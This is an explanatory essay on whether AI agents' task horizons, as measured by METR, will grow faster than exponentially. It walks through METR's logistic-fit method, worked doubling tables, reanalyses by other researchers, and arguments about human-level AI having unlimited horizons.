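# The case for superexponential growth in AI agent task horizons

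## What a task horizon is and what superexponential growth would mean

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, writing code, running commands and reading the results without human help. Its task horizon, or time horizon, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs to do the same task. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

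Some forecasters argue that task horizons will grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Agents would then get from day-long tasks to year-long ones much sooner than steady doubling implies. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows how much this assumption can matter. In the AI Futures Model, a detailed forecasting model with 33 parameters, changing only the parameter that governs superexponential growth can move the predicted arrival of an "automated coder", an AI able to take over an AI company's coding work, from 2028 to 2049.

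### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) began with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One task that takes about an hour is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples alone. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing code for a graphics processor. A program scores every result.

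METR bases a task's length on how long it takes humans. It timed professionals, who had about five years of experience on average, on most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each of these tasks, because it gives less weight than the ordinary average to one very slow attempt. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

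Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Success rates fall as human time rises, and Kwa and colleagues describe the fall with a logistic curve:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and h and β are fitted for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as t increases.

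The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Since σ reaches 0.8 when its argument is about 1.39, the 80% horizon is shorter than h by a factor that depends only on β. In METR's data, that factor was between four and six. At a factor of five, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of two hours and, because the curve is symmetric, succeeds at 20% of fifty-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because h and β determine the whole curve. METR (2026) notes that better results on very long tasks can therefore flatten the curve and lower an agent's 80% horizon.

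A task horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, expressed as the time they take humans. It is most often misread as the time an agent can keep working, but running for a week would not by itself give an agent a one-week horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than humans do, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon may need only an hour or two for a 16-hour task.

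A task also isn't long just because it involves a lot of work. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its model of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. The argument for superexponential growth concerns what an agent needs to complete this kind of connected work.

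Task lengths are based on how long a person new to the project would take. On a handful of real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The 50% success rate is an average over easy and hard tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The figures apply to software and research tasks; horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, according to METR's note on limits.

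The measure is weakest for long horizons, and METR marks any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only five of the 31 tasks that were eight hours or longer had human timings. An error that scaled every task's length by the same factor would matter little, because it would shift the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. But a systematic error in the lengths of only the long tasks could create or hide the kind of bend in the trend that this debate is about.

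### Constant and shrinking doubling times

The doubling time is the calendar time it takes for the horizon of the best available models to double. Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant, however short it is, and superexponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis is a doubling, exponential growth is a straight line and superexponential growth curves upward.

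The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours, the top of METR's reliable range, and assumes that the next doubling takes four months, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave as a possible pace for 2024. It compares growth with a constant doubling time to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long as 16 hours, or almost exactly seven doublings.

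| Doublings | Horizon (hours) | Months elapsed at a constant 4 months | Months elapsed if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 64 | 8 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 128 | 12 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 256 | 16 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 512 | 20 | 16.4 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 24 | 18.7 |
| 7 | 2,048 | 28 | 20.9 |

The task horizon reaches a work-year after 28 months at the constant pace and after about 21 at the shrinking one. Early on, the two are hard to tell apart because the gap after three doublings is only about five weeks, less than the usual wait between major models. The gap grows much larger later. Another seven doublings after the work-year, to tasks of more than a century of human work, would take until month 56 at the constant pace and until month 31 at the shrinking one.

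The shrinking doubling times also have a finite sum. Adding 4 months, 3.6, 3.24 and so on gives a total that approaches 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit in before month 40. The horizon after m months is 16 × (1 − m/40) raised to the power −6.6, which goes to infinity as m approaches 40. This kind of curve is called hyperbolic. Growth is hyperbolic whenever each doubling time is shorter than the last by a constant percentage, but superexponential growth need not be hyperbolic. If doubling times shrank towards a floor of two months, for example, the curve would bend upward but would not reach infinity at any finite date.

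The 10% cut is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. With a 5% cut per doubling, the horizon reaches a work-year after about 24 months and becomes infinite after 80. With a 20% cut, it reaches a work-year after about 16 months and becomes infinite after 20.

Errors about how horizons grow shift a forecast far more than errors about today's horizon. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, whose horizon they estimated at 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, the trend would reach a working month of 167 hours 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would slip by 0.6 years. If instead the doubling time were twice as long, it would slip by 4.8 years.

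### Three claims under one word

The dispute goes back to METR's first publication on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced a consistently exponential trend on 19 March. In the accompanying paper, Kwa and colleagues reported that an exponential fitted the data very well, while linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. They did not try more flexible curves because they had only twelve frontier models, but their appendix lists several reasons why the trend might speed up. In the replies to the announcement, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that each doubling might take 10% less time than the last, a figure he and his co-authors soon used in their scenario *AI 2027*. Other readers pointed out that AI tools were already helping AI researchers. People have since used "superexponential" loosely, for at least three different ideas.

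One idea is that each doubling of task length takes less extra skill than the last. An agent may have to learn to plan or to check its own work to get from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks, but an agent that can already do a one-year task may need very little more skill to do a two-year one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that, for software tasks whose results are easy to check, each doubling gets easier beyond some point if an AI is general enough and keeps noticing and repairing its mistakes. This is inherent superexponentiality, the claim that horizons would grow faster than exponentially even if AI did nothing to speed up AI research. Models could keep improving at their old pace, but each further gain in skill would add more hours to the tasks they can do.

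The research feedback argument is that if AI systems do part of the work of building better AI systems, their skill improves faster, and so the horizon grows faster. Kwa and colleagues thought substantial automation of AI research was likely once horizons reached tens of hours. This feedback could speed up horizon growth even if each doubling were no easier for long tasks than for short ones.

A regime shift is a one-time change to a faster but constant growth rate. *METR Time Horizons* describes a change from roughly threefold growth a year before 2024 to about tenfold, with the doubling time falling from 7.6 months to 3.6. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and considers a return to slower growth likely in 2026 or 2027, once that training accounts for a large share of spending on compute. Kwa and colleagues raised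 a similar possibility, that training models to act as agents had given a one-time boost from easy gains. A regime shift is not superexponential, because it consists of two exponentials in succession, but a smooth curve fitted across both will show growth still accelerating after the acceleration has stopped.

The three differ in how they affect the number of doublings per month, which equals the doublings per point of general capability times the points gained per month. Here, "general capability" means a broad score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. Inherent superexponentiality keeps raising the doublings per point, while research feedback keeps raising the points gained per month. A regime shift raises one of these factors once, after which that factor stays at its new level.

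Suppose, with invented numbers, that models gain one point a month and that the horizon doubles with every four points.

- Under inherent superexponentiality, the next doublings cost 3.6 points, then 3.24, while models still gain one point a month. The horizon curves upward on a logarithmic chart against date, and it curves upward against capability too.
- Under research feedback, every doubling still costs four points, but models gain those four points in 3.6 months, then in 3.24. The chart against date is identical to the one for inherent superexponentiality. The chart against capability is a straight line.
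- Under a regime shift, models gained half a point a month until some date and have gained one point a month since. The chart against date has two straight stretches with a corner between them, an eight-month doubling time before it and four months after. Against capability the line stays straight, unless the shift came from training aimed specially at long tasks, in which case a single step or corner could appear there as well.

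The chart people usually argue over, which plots horizon against date, cannot distinguish inherent superexponentiality from research feedback, and it can hide either one. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the growth of horizons somewhat. If models gained capability more slowly just as each doubling of the horizon began to need a smaller gain, the two effects could cancel and the line would stay straight. A straight line is therefore weaker evidence against inherent superexponentiality than it looks.

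The chart of task horizon against capability is the better test, but it has one serious weakness. Whoever builds a capability index chooses how to space the scores, and a different spacing at the top of the scale would bend a straight line or straighten a curved one. An upward bend on that chart therefore supports inherent superexponentiality only if there is separate reason to think a point at the top of the scale represents as much skill as a point at the bottom.

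## Does doubling the length of a task require less additional skill?

Going from one-hour tasks to four-hour tasks takes two doublings, and going from a working week to a working month takes about two as well. If horizons grow exponentially while models improve at a steady pace, both steps must require the same amount of additional skill. Proponents of inherent superexponentiality think the step from a week to a month requires much less.

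Forecasts are sensitive even to small differences in how much less effort each doubling takes than the one before. In the AI Futures Model, the parameter d is the effort each doubling takes relative to the previous one, and a d of 1 gives exponential growth. According to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, raising d from 0.92 to 1 and leaving everything else at its default moves the model's date for superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045. Yet 0.92 is a mild assumption, since the seven doublings from 16 hours to a work-year would still take 5.5 times the effort of the first one, compared with seven times when d is 1.

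If doublings get easier, a one-year horizon takes less skill than it appears to. A critic can fairly argue that forecasters who treat a one-year horizon as enough for an AI to replace an engineer should therefore require a longer one. The usual defence is that finishing year-long projects is direct evidence that an AI can do the job, however little extra skill that took beyond finishing month-long ones.

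### From a week to a month

The argument is based on what people have to learn to work on longer tasks. A programmer who makes steady progress for a week can already plan ahead, track down subtle bugs and catch mistakes before they spread, and the fourth week requires the same skills. The intuition is strongest for extremely long tasks, since hardly anyone would guess that going from a million-year project to a ten-million-year one takes as much extra ability as going from one hour to ten.

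An agent could also split a month-long task into four week-long pieces, writing down where things stand after each one, but this wouldn't by itself lengthen its horizon. An agent that succeeds at half of all week-long pieces will complete four in a row only 6% of the time. To have a 50% chance of finishing the whole month's work, it would need to succeed at 84% of them, and on METR's curve an agent that good at week-long tasks would already have a horizon of a month or more.

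Checking its work would help the agent. Suppose it can always tell a failed piece from a good one, and each new try at a piece has the same 50% chance of success. Three tries per piece then give it a 59% chance at the month. Seven tries per piece give it a better than even chance at a year of 50 weeks, and thirteen do the same for a century. Under these assumptions the agent needs more attempts for a century than for a month but no more skill, so its horizon could grow superexponentially even if its skill stayed the same.

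The weak assumption is that each new attempt is independent of the earlier ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examines METR's records of one AI attempting the same task several times. If the attempts had been independent, about 60% of these sets would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. An agent that fails because it lacks knowledge it needs will usually fail again. Checking therefore extends the horizon only if the agent can also work out why it failed and try something different.

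Hiring offers another reason to expect the step to be small. Employers often give candidates a trial of about a week for jobs that may last years. This practice would make little sense unless people who do well for a week usually do well for a year.

Performance on short tasks is much less closely linked to performance on long ones in AI systems than in people. Current models can pass many work trials but can do far fewer of the jobs those trials are for. They also do very well on IQ tests, but scores that tend to correlate with career success in people are a poor guide to how useful a model is at work. A week's trial works for people partly because those who have the abilities it tests usually also have the ones it doesn't, such as remembering why the team rejected a design two months ago. But developers can train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble the trial without giving it those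 other abilities.

METR's tasks resemble work trials more than ordinary days at work, with complete instructions and a program that scores the result. Most human projects that last for months involve other people, but METR's tasks are all self-contained, and none requires an agent to go back and forth with a person. METR therefore can't say whether a three-year horizon would mean three years of work with a manager's normal feedback or three years of work alone.

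If the argument is right about real weeks of work, horizons should start to accelerate once agents can do a real week's work, and by then their horizon on METR's cleaner tasks may be far longer than a week. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares benchmark-based estimates with records of how AI performs on research tasks at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as the real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. If those ratios also held for longer tasks, which nobody has shown, a real working week would correspond to a test horizon of eight to ten months.

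AI research may be a partial exception. The field moves so quickly that few projects at an AI company are likely to last much more than a year, and such work may be easier to divide. If so, horizons for AI research could start growing superexponentially before horizons for other jobs do.

### Models with a constant cost per doubling

A simple model in Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* shows how every doubling of task length could require the same improvement in skill. It starts from the idea that a longer task is more likely to contain one especially hard part, and that this part decides whether an agent succeeds. The model gives each task a number n_T and each AI a number n_M. For each attempt, it draws n_T random numbers for the task and n_M for the AI from the same distribution. The AI succeeds if its highest number is greater than the task's highest.

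Each of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the highest of all, so the chance that the highest belongs to the AI is

p(success) = n_M / (n_M + n_T)

If n_T is the length of the task in minutes, an AI with n_M = 60 has a horizon of one hour.

| n_T | Success with n_M = 60 | Success with n_M = 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 80% | 89% |
| 60 | 50% | 67% |
| 120 | 33% | 50% |
| 240 | 20% | 33% |

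Doubling n_M doubles both the horizon and the odds of success on every task. This is still true when n_M rises from 6,000 to 12,000, so every doubling of the horizon requires the same proportional increase in the odds. Hilton took this idea from research on the board game Hex, where an agent with twice as much computing power as its opponent wins about two-thirds of the time. If n_M grows in proportion to the computing power behind an AI, and that power grows exponentially, the horizon does too.

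The formula is METR's logistic curve with its slope β fixed at 1, so Hilton tested it by running METR's code for 14 AI models. The slopes ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 and averaged about 0.86. He would expect slopes slightly below 1 if human times are a noisy measure of n_T.

If longer tasks were bunched closely together in difficulty, as the week-to-month argument suggests, β would drop as horizons grew, because success would fall off more gently with task length for strong models than for weak ones. Hilton's figures show no such drop. GPT-2, with a horizon of about two seconds, has a slope of 0.71, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour, has a slope of 1.01. However, the comparison stops at one hour, and a low slope in a newer model would be hard to interpret. METR (2026) warns that the logistic fit is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks, which tend to flatten it.

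The human testers have a slope of 0.56, lower than that of any AI model in the table. Doubling a task's length cut the testers' odds of success by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 1.8 for the average AI. This fits the view that people's skill carries over from short tasks to long ones better than AI models' does. The evidence is weak, because the human figure pools people of different abilities, which flattens the curve, and because METR's testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

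Hilton's model depends on n_T rising in proportion to task length, which proponents of easier doublings deny. They could argue that a month-long project contains fewer than four times as many separate difficulties as a week-long one because much of the later work resembles the earlier work. If n_T grew with the square root of length, a fourfold increase in length would only double it, and doubling the horizon would require n_M to rise by 41% instead of 100%. The horizon would still grow exponentially, but with a shorter doubling time. For superexponential growth, the relationship between n_T and length would have to keep weakening as tasks get longer.

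Hilton also points out that an agent can fail on a part that isn't the hardest one. He was responding to the philosopher Toby Ord, whose model gives an agent a constant chance of failure at each step. Ord replied that it would be more natural for an agent to face the parts one after another. A theory built that way also gives exponential growth, and it goes further by suggesting what drives the growth.

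A task can be modeled as a series of subtasks drawn from a large pool, with human time as a rough count of them. If an agent can't do a fraction P of the pool, its chance of finishing a task with n subtasks is (1 − P)^n. It has an even chance at 34 subtasks when P is 2%, at 69 when P is 1%, and at 138 when P is 0.5%. The horizon, the length at which the agent has an even chance, is roughly 0.69 / P, so halving P doubles the horizon at any length. Steady exponential growth means that P halves at regular intervals.

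Training data could explain the regular halving. AI developers have increased the amount of data they train on roughly exponentially, and many quantities in machine learning follow power laws, falling by a fixed percentage each time some input doubles. Suppose, for illustration, that P is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. Tenfold more data each year would then raise the horizon 3.2-fold a year, doubling it about every seven months. If data grew only fourfold a year, the horizon would double every twelve months. On this theory, horizons would grow superexponentially only if the supply of relevant data did too.

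The link to data is a guess, and it does not explain why the same model does better when it has more time to reason. The theory also assumes that longer tasks draw proportionally more subtasks from the same pool. Repetition in long projects would make them easier than the theory predicts, while coordinating many parts, which short tasks hardly require, would make them harder.

### Difficulty against human time

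Researchers can measure how difficulty rises with length, at least for tasks that exist. METR's method doesn't measure it, because Kwa and colleagues defined a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so every doubling adds the same amount of difficulty. Item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams, instead estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

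Nguyen and Fithian applied this approach to 228 METR tasks and 26 AIs. In the simpler of their two models,

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log t)

where α is the ability of the AI, t is the human time and f converts time into difficulty. METR's method makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it be a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, which could rise steeply, gently or not at all. Their fuller model also gave each task a difficulty of its own, scattered around the curve, and allowed for similarities between related tasks and between repeated attempts.

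The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line everywhere else. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To test whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, Nguyen and Fithian fitted the models on some task families and predicted results on the others. Both flexible models did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the flexible curves and the straight line give almost the same success rates.

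The week-to-month argument needs the curve to flatten at the long end and stay flat, but this curve flattens earlier and becomes steep again after half an hour. Between 30 minutes and 30 hours, which is almost six doublings, each doubling appears to require about the same amount of additional skill. This is the most direct evidence available on whether doublings had already begun to get easier, and it suggests that they had not. The flat stretch may be partly due to the particular tasks METR had at those lengths. METR (2026) notes that with so few tasks, whichever types happen to be common at a given length have a lot of influence.

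The evidence is too coarse to rule out a mild effect. If each doubling from half an hour upward took 8% less additional skill than the last, the sixth would still take about two-thirds as much as the first. A curve that flattened this gradually could easily look straight, because METR has few long tasks and has timed few of those. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the data don't cover any of the step from a week to a month. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume in advance that longer tasks will stay on the line, and they note that the curve could become unusually flat or steep.

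Other research has found that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time throughout. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated difficulty from AI models' results on METR's original 170 tasks and several other benchmarks, then compared it with human time on the METR tasks. A straight line against log time explained 81% of the variation, and each unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. Doubling a task's length would therefore add about 0.85 units of difficulty, whether the task started at a minute or a day.

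Liu and colleagues' result conflicts with Nguyen and Fithian's less than it seems to. Liu and colleagues fitted only a line, which can account for most of the variation across tasks from seconds to hours while missing a flat stretch in the middle. Their theoretical argument for using a line also assumed that capability and horizons both grow exponentially. Their result is good evidence that difficulty rises with log time over a wide range, but a poor test of whether the rise slows for the longest tasks.

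### Horizon against a capability index

A second test is whether each doubling of the horizon takes fewer points on a capability index as models improve. Naam reports as a rule of thumb that, among the models METR tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponded to a gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A gradual fall in the skill required per doubling would be hard to detect because it is small compared with the measurement errors. If every doubling required five points, five doublings would require 25. If the first required five points and each later one required 8% less than the one before, the total would be about 21. That four-point gap is less than one doubling requires, and METR (2026) says the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which is one doubling each way. Some of that error cancels when researchers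 compare models tested on the same tasks, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. Even so, data from a few dozen models cannot show reliably whether the skill required per doubling has fallen from five points to four.

Trends by date have the same problem. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's results. The curves fit the past data almost equally well but gave very different forecasts.

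More models would reduce this uncertainty, but the spacing of the index would still depend on the curve Epoch AI chose to convert benchmark scores into capability. That curve is S-shaped, like METR's. On it, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark is one unit of improvement and a rise from 50% to 88% is two, before the index adjusts for how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A different curve could rank the models in the same order with different gaps between them.

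METR's horizons may not be independent enough of ability to be compared with the Epoch index. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability scores from their fuller model, which contain no conversion into human time, and found that they matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the same model's horizons did. In effect, METR's chart already plots something close to an ability score, labelled in hours. A straight line between METR's horizons and the Epoch index could therefore mean mainly that two ability scores agree, and it could stay straight even if the relationship between skill and human time were curved.

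Forecasters nevertheless use the index to estimate horizons that METR cannot measure. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* does this for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model scored about eight points higher on Anthropic's version of the index (AECI). Anthropic's fitted trend implied that progress had become 4.28 times as fast, so the essay counted the two months as 8.6. At one doubling every three months, that took the horizon from 12 hours to 87. At Anthropic's earlier pace, the eight points represented about six months of progress, which would give about 49 hours. At five points per doubling, they would give 36 hours, if that rule carries over to Anthropic's scale and to the 50% horizon. METR cannot determine which estimate is closest, because all three are far above the range its tasks can measure reliably.

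## The argument from unlimited human horizons

METR's tasks are too short to show whether doublings get easier beyond 30 hours, but one argument for superexponential growth doesn't depend on that evidence. Kokotajlo made it in March 2025, in the replies to METR's announcement of the seven-month trend. He started from a possible end point, an AI that can do everything skilled people can, and worked out what shape the horizon curve must have to reach it.

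He imagined an AI that can do tasks of ten human years with almost perfect reliability. If horizons grow exponentially, this AI needs four more doublings before it can do tasks of 160 years, which would take another two years at six months each. Kokotajlo found it implausible that an AI could be so good at ten-year tasks and still be unable to do longer ones. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

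1. Capable people have no fixed task length beyond which they can no longer do the work.
2. An AI that matches them at everything would have no such limit either, so its horizon would be infinite.
3. Under exponential growth, the horizon is finite at every date.
4. If AI ever matches capable people, its horizon must therefore grow faster than exponentially at some point and pass through all the remaining doublings at once.

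Kwa and colleagues give a similar argument in their appendix. If an AI completes every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least X%, its X% horizon is infinite by definition. They point out that such an AI would still be unable to do some things, but task length would no longer cause its failures.

The first premise is less clear than it looks, because nobody has ever spent 160 years on a task. One could instead count a year's work by 160 people, but large teams lose time to coordination and onboarding, and 20 people working for eight years might achieve much more. The length of a task that exceeds a working lifetime therefore depends on what kind of team one imagines doing it.

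### Whether the trend has to bend

The conclusion that growth will become superexponential assumes that AI will reach human level, which is part of what is in dispute. If reaching human level requires an infinite horizon and horizons are growing exponentially, then either that growth will become superexponential or the present course of development will never produce a human-level AI. Someone who doubts that current methods can reach human level could accept all three premises and conclude that the present course will fall short.

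A superhuman AI might not need an infinite horizon. An AI that succeeded at half of all tasks that take a million work-years would be superhuman for any practical purpose, and exponential growth would be enough to produce it. Going from 16 hours to a million work-years takes about 27 doublings, or nine years at a constant four months per doubling.

Even if the bend is certain, it may come from the unit of measurement. Suppose someone had tracked chess computers by how long a grandmaster needed to think per move to beat the best one. That number would have risen steadily until shortly after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, then gone to infinity, because no amount of thinking time would have been enough. A direct measure of playing strength would have shown nothing unusual at that point. Human working time may likewise be a good scale only for AI systems weaker than people.

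If so, the bend gives no reason to expect human-level AI sooner. A forecaster who infers the bend from the belief that such an AI will arrive already has a date in mind, and the inference can't make that date earlier. It could make the date later if the forecaster had assumed that a ten-year horizon was enough for human-level AI and now requires an infinite one.

### Human success by task length

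The second premise does not follow from METR's definition of a horizon, because METR scores each attempt against a fixed standard, not against how often people succeed. If people fail more often on longer tasks, an AI could match them at every task length and still have a finite horizon.

METR's human testers succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks lasting seconds, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at longer tasks, which ran from a minute to 30 hours. When METR fitted its usual curve to the human results, the testers' 50% horizon was about an hour and a half. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay that reanalyses these results, the curve gives people a 22% chance of success at 16 hours. Extended far beyond the tasks anyone attempted, it gives about 7% for a working month of 167 hours and 2% for a work-year. The essay gives 3% for a month, which fits a month of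 about 720 hours, counted around the clock.

Kwa and colleagues consider the human horizon artificially low. METR paid testers for up to eight hours per task, so one might have expected a horizon of about that length, but rewarding success encouraged testers to guess quickly or abandon hard tasks for others. Some also lacked the right expertise. Better-paid and better-matched people would probably do much better, but nobody has measured how much better, or whether their success rate would stop falling beyond some task length.

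Human success rates on very long tasks may also be low. METR bases a task's length on how long it takes the people who succeed at it. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but calling it a seven-year task for mathematicians would be misleading, since many skilled ones had tried and failed. If most ten-year tasks are like this, an AI that completes half of them may already be better than any person. Human level would then correspond to a finite but unknown horizon.

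When pressed in the replies, Kokotajlo accepted that the definition of a horizon matters. If it means the task length up to which an AI does as well as professionals, it becomes infinite once the AI matches them at everything. If it means the longest task the AI can complete at all, he agreed that it could grow smoothly for a billion years without becoming infinite. The forecast he and his co-authors published with *AI 2027* included the same qualification and cited METR's human results. They thought that extremely long but finite horizons would still somewhat support superexponential growth, but were unsure how relevant this was to the range they were forecasting.

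METR's formula also gives a finite horizon whenever an AI's fitted success rate falls with task length. If the slope β is above zero, the fitted rate approaches zero for very long tasks and must pass 50% on the way. If an AI's true success rate levelled off at 70%, for example, its 50% horizon would be infinite and its 80% horizon finite, but the formula would give a finite number for both. The formula is only a convenient description, and a METR researcher said in a later discussion that METR could replace it if a different curve fit the data better.

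Whether success could level off depends on why long tasks are hard. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* separates the difficulty of finding the right approach from the number of steps where something can go wrong. A more capable AI could completely overcome the difficulty of finding the right approach. But if every step carries even a tiny risk of a mistake that the AI never repairs, and that risk doesn't shrink as the task goes on, the AI will almost certainly fail a long enough task. If the risk falls during the task, as Weibull curves fitted to human results suggest, the horizon can be much longer and still be finite.

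An AI's horizon also depends on how tasks are scored. Suppose an AI is writing a video game and has a 1% chance of ruining each level. If every level must work, the AI has a 37% chance of passing with 100 levels and almost no chance with 1,000. If only 80% of the levels must work, it will almost certainly pass in both cases. METR's tasks include both kinds of scoring, so an AI with a fixed error rate could have a finite horizon on some of them and an unlimited one on others.

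One of the *AI 2027* forecasters later guessed that a human-level AI would have an infinite horizon on an ideal set of tasks, without the ambiguities and bugs that make some real tasks impossible to pass. The reply was that no complex system is perfectly reliable. An AI that succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks would complete ten in a row only about 90% of the time, and a typical ten-million-year task should be at least as hard as that. The forecaster called this the main reason to doubt that horizons would ever become infinite, but also found it strange to think that the most intelligent possible AI would almost always fail once tasks reached some length.

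### Measuring AI against people

Kokotajlo's argument works better if the horizon is redefined as the longest task at which an AI succeeds at least as often as people do. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* calculates this human-relative horizon from METR's fitted curves. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the human testers, but its success rate fell faster as tasks got longer. The two curves crossed at about four and a half hours, which is GPT-5's human-relative horizon.

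To see how the crossing point can go to infinity, let b be the amount by which the log-odds of success fall with each doubling of task length. If the AI's 50% horizon is L doublings longer than the human one, the curves cross this many doublings beyond the AI's horizon:

b_human × L / (b_AI − b_human)

For METR's testers, b is 0.38. The table shows a hypothetical AI whose 50% horizon stays at 196 minutes, twice that of the testers, while its b falls towards 0.38.

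| b of the AI | Length at which the curves cross | AI's success at a working month (testers: 7%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 12 hours | 4% |
| 0.48 | 46 hours | 6% |
| 0.43 | 634 hours | 8% |
| 0.40 | about 860 work-years | 9% |
| 0.38 | never | 10% |

The human-relative horizon rises from half a day to infinity, but the AI's chance of completing a month-long task rises only from 4% to 10%, and its 50% horizon doesn't change. An infinite human-relative horizon means only that the AI fails no more often than people do, and people may fail often.

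Something like this has already happened with a real model. When METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the model's b was 0.40, compared with 0.58 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The human-relative horizon was 440 minutes for the OpenAI model and 444 billion minutes (about 3.7 million work-years) for Claude. On METR's usual measure, Claude's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes.

According to the essay, the 444 billion figure shouldn't be taken literally, because tiny errors in b change the result enormously when the two slopes are almost equal. The essay also includes a calculation for stronger human testers, who would succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. Changing this one uncertain assumption about people cuts Claude's human-relative horizon by a factor of about 12 billion, to 35.9 minutes, which is slightly below the OpenAI model's 39.4.

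Claude's curve was flat partly because it did slightly worse than earlier models on short tasks. A critic in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a discussion of the essay, suspected that unexpected failures on easier tasks explained much of the result. The critic also looked at the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, which grows as the curve flattens. This ratio was about 10.6 for Claude but ranged from 3.5 to 6.8 across twelve OpenAI models, with no consistent trend that the critic could see. The essay's author replied that a regression on OpenAI's models did show the slope flattening over time (p ≈ 0.04), though the trend was noisy.

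Before adding Claude Opus 4.5, the essay found that human-relative horizons had doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the same models' 50% horizons. A statistical comparison that penalises extra parameters gave a hyperbolic curve 99% of the weight for human-relative horizons, but only 45% for METR's measure. The result was sensitive to choices such as leaving out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which METR couldn't test in the same way as later models. A hyperbolic curve would also appear if the AI slopes were steadily approaching the human one, so the fit is better evidence that human-relative horizons are accelerating than that the length of task AI can complete is.

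METR's own measure shows no sign of a jump at that point. Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with the testers' slope, but Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, two or three times as long as Opus 4.5's. Overtaking METR's testers evidently did not make the usual horizon infinite, though overtaking more capable and better-motivated people would be a stricter test.

### When the bend could come

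If an AI's horizon becomes infinite on some definition, its growth can't have been exponential all the way. Many curves are still possible. Each doubling could take 10% less time than the one before, starting today, or doubling times could stay constant for years and then fall sharply. The critic of the 444-billion-minute figure expected exponential growth until the last few doublings.

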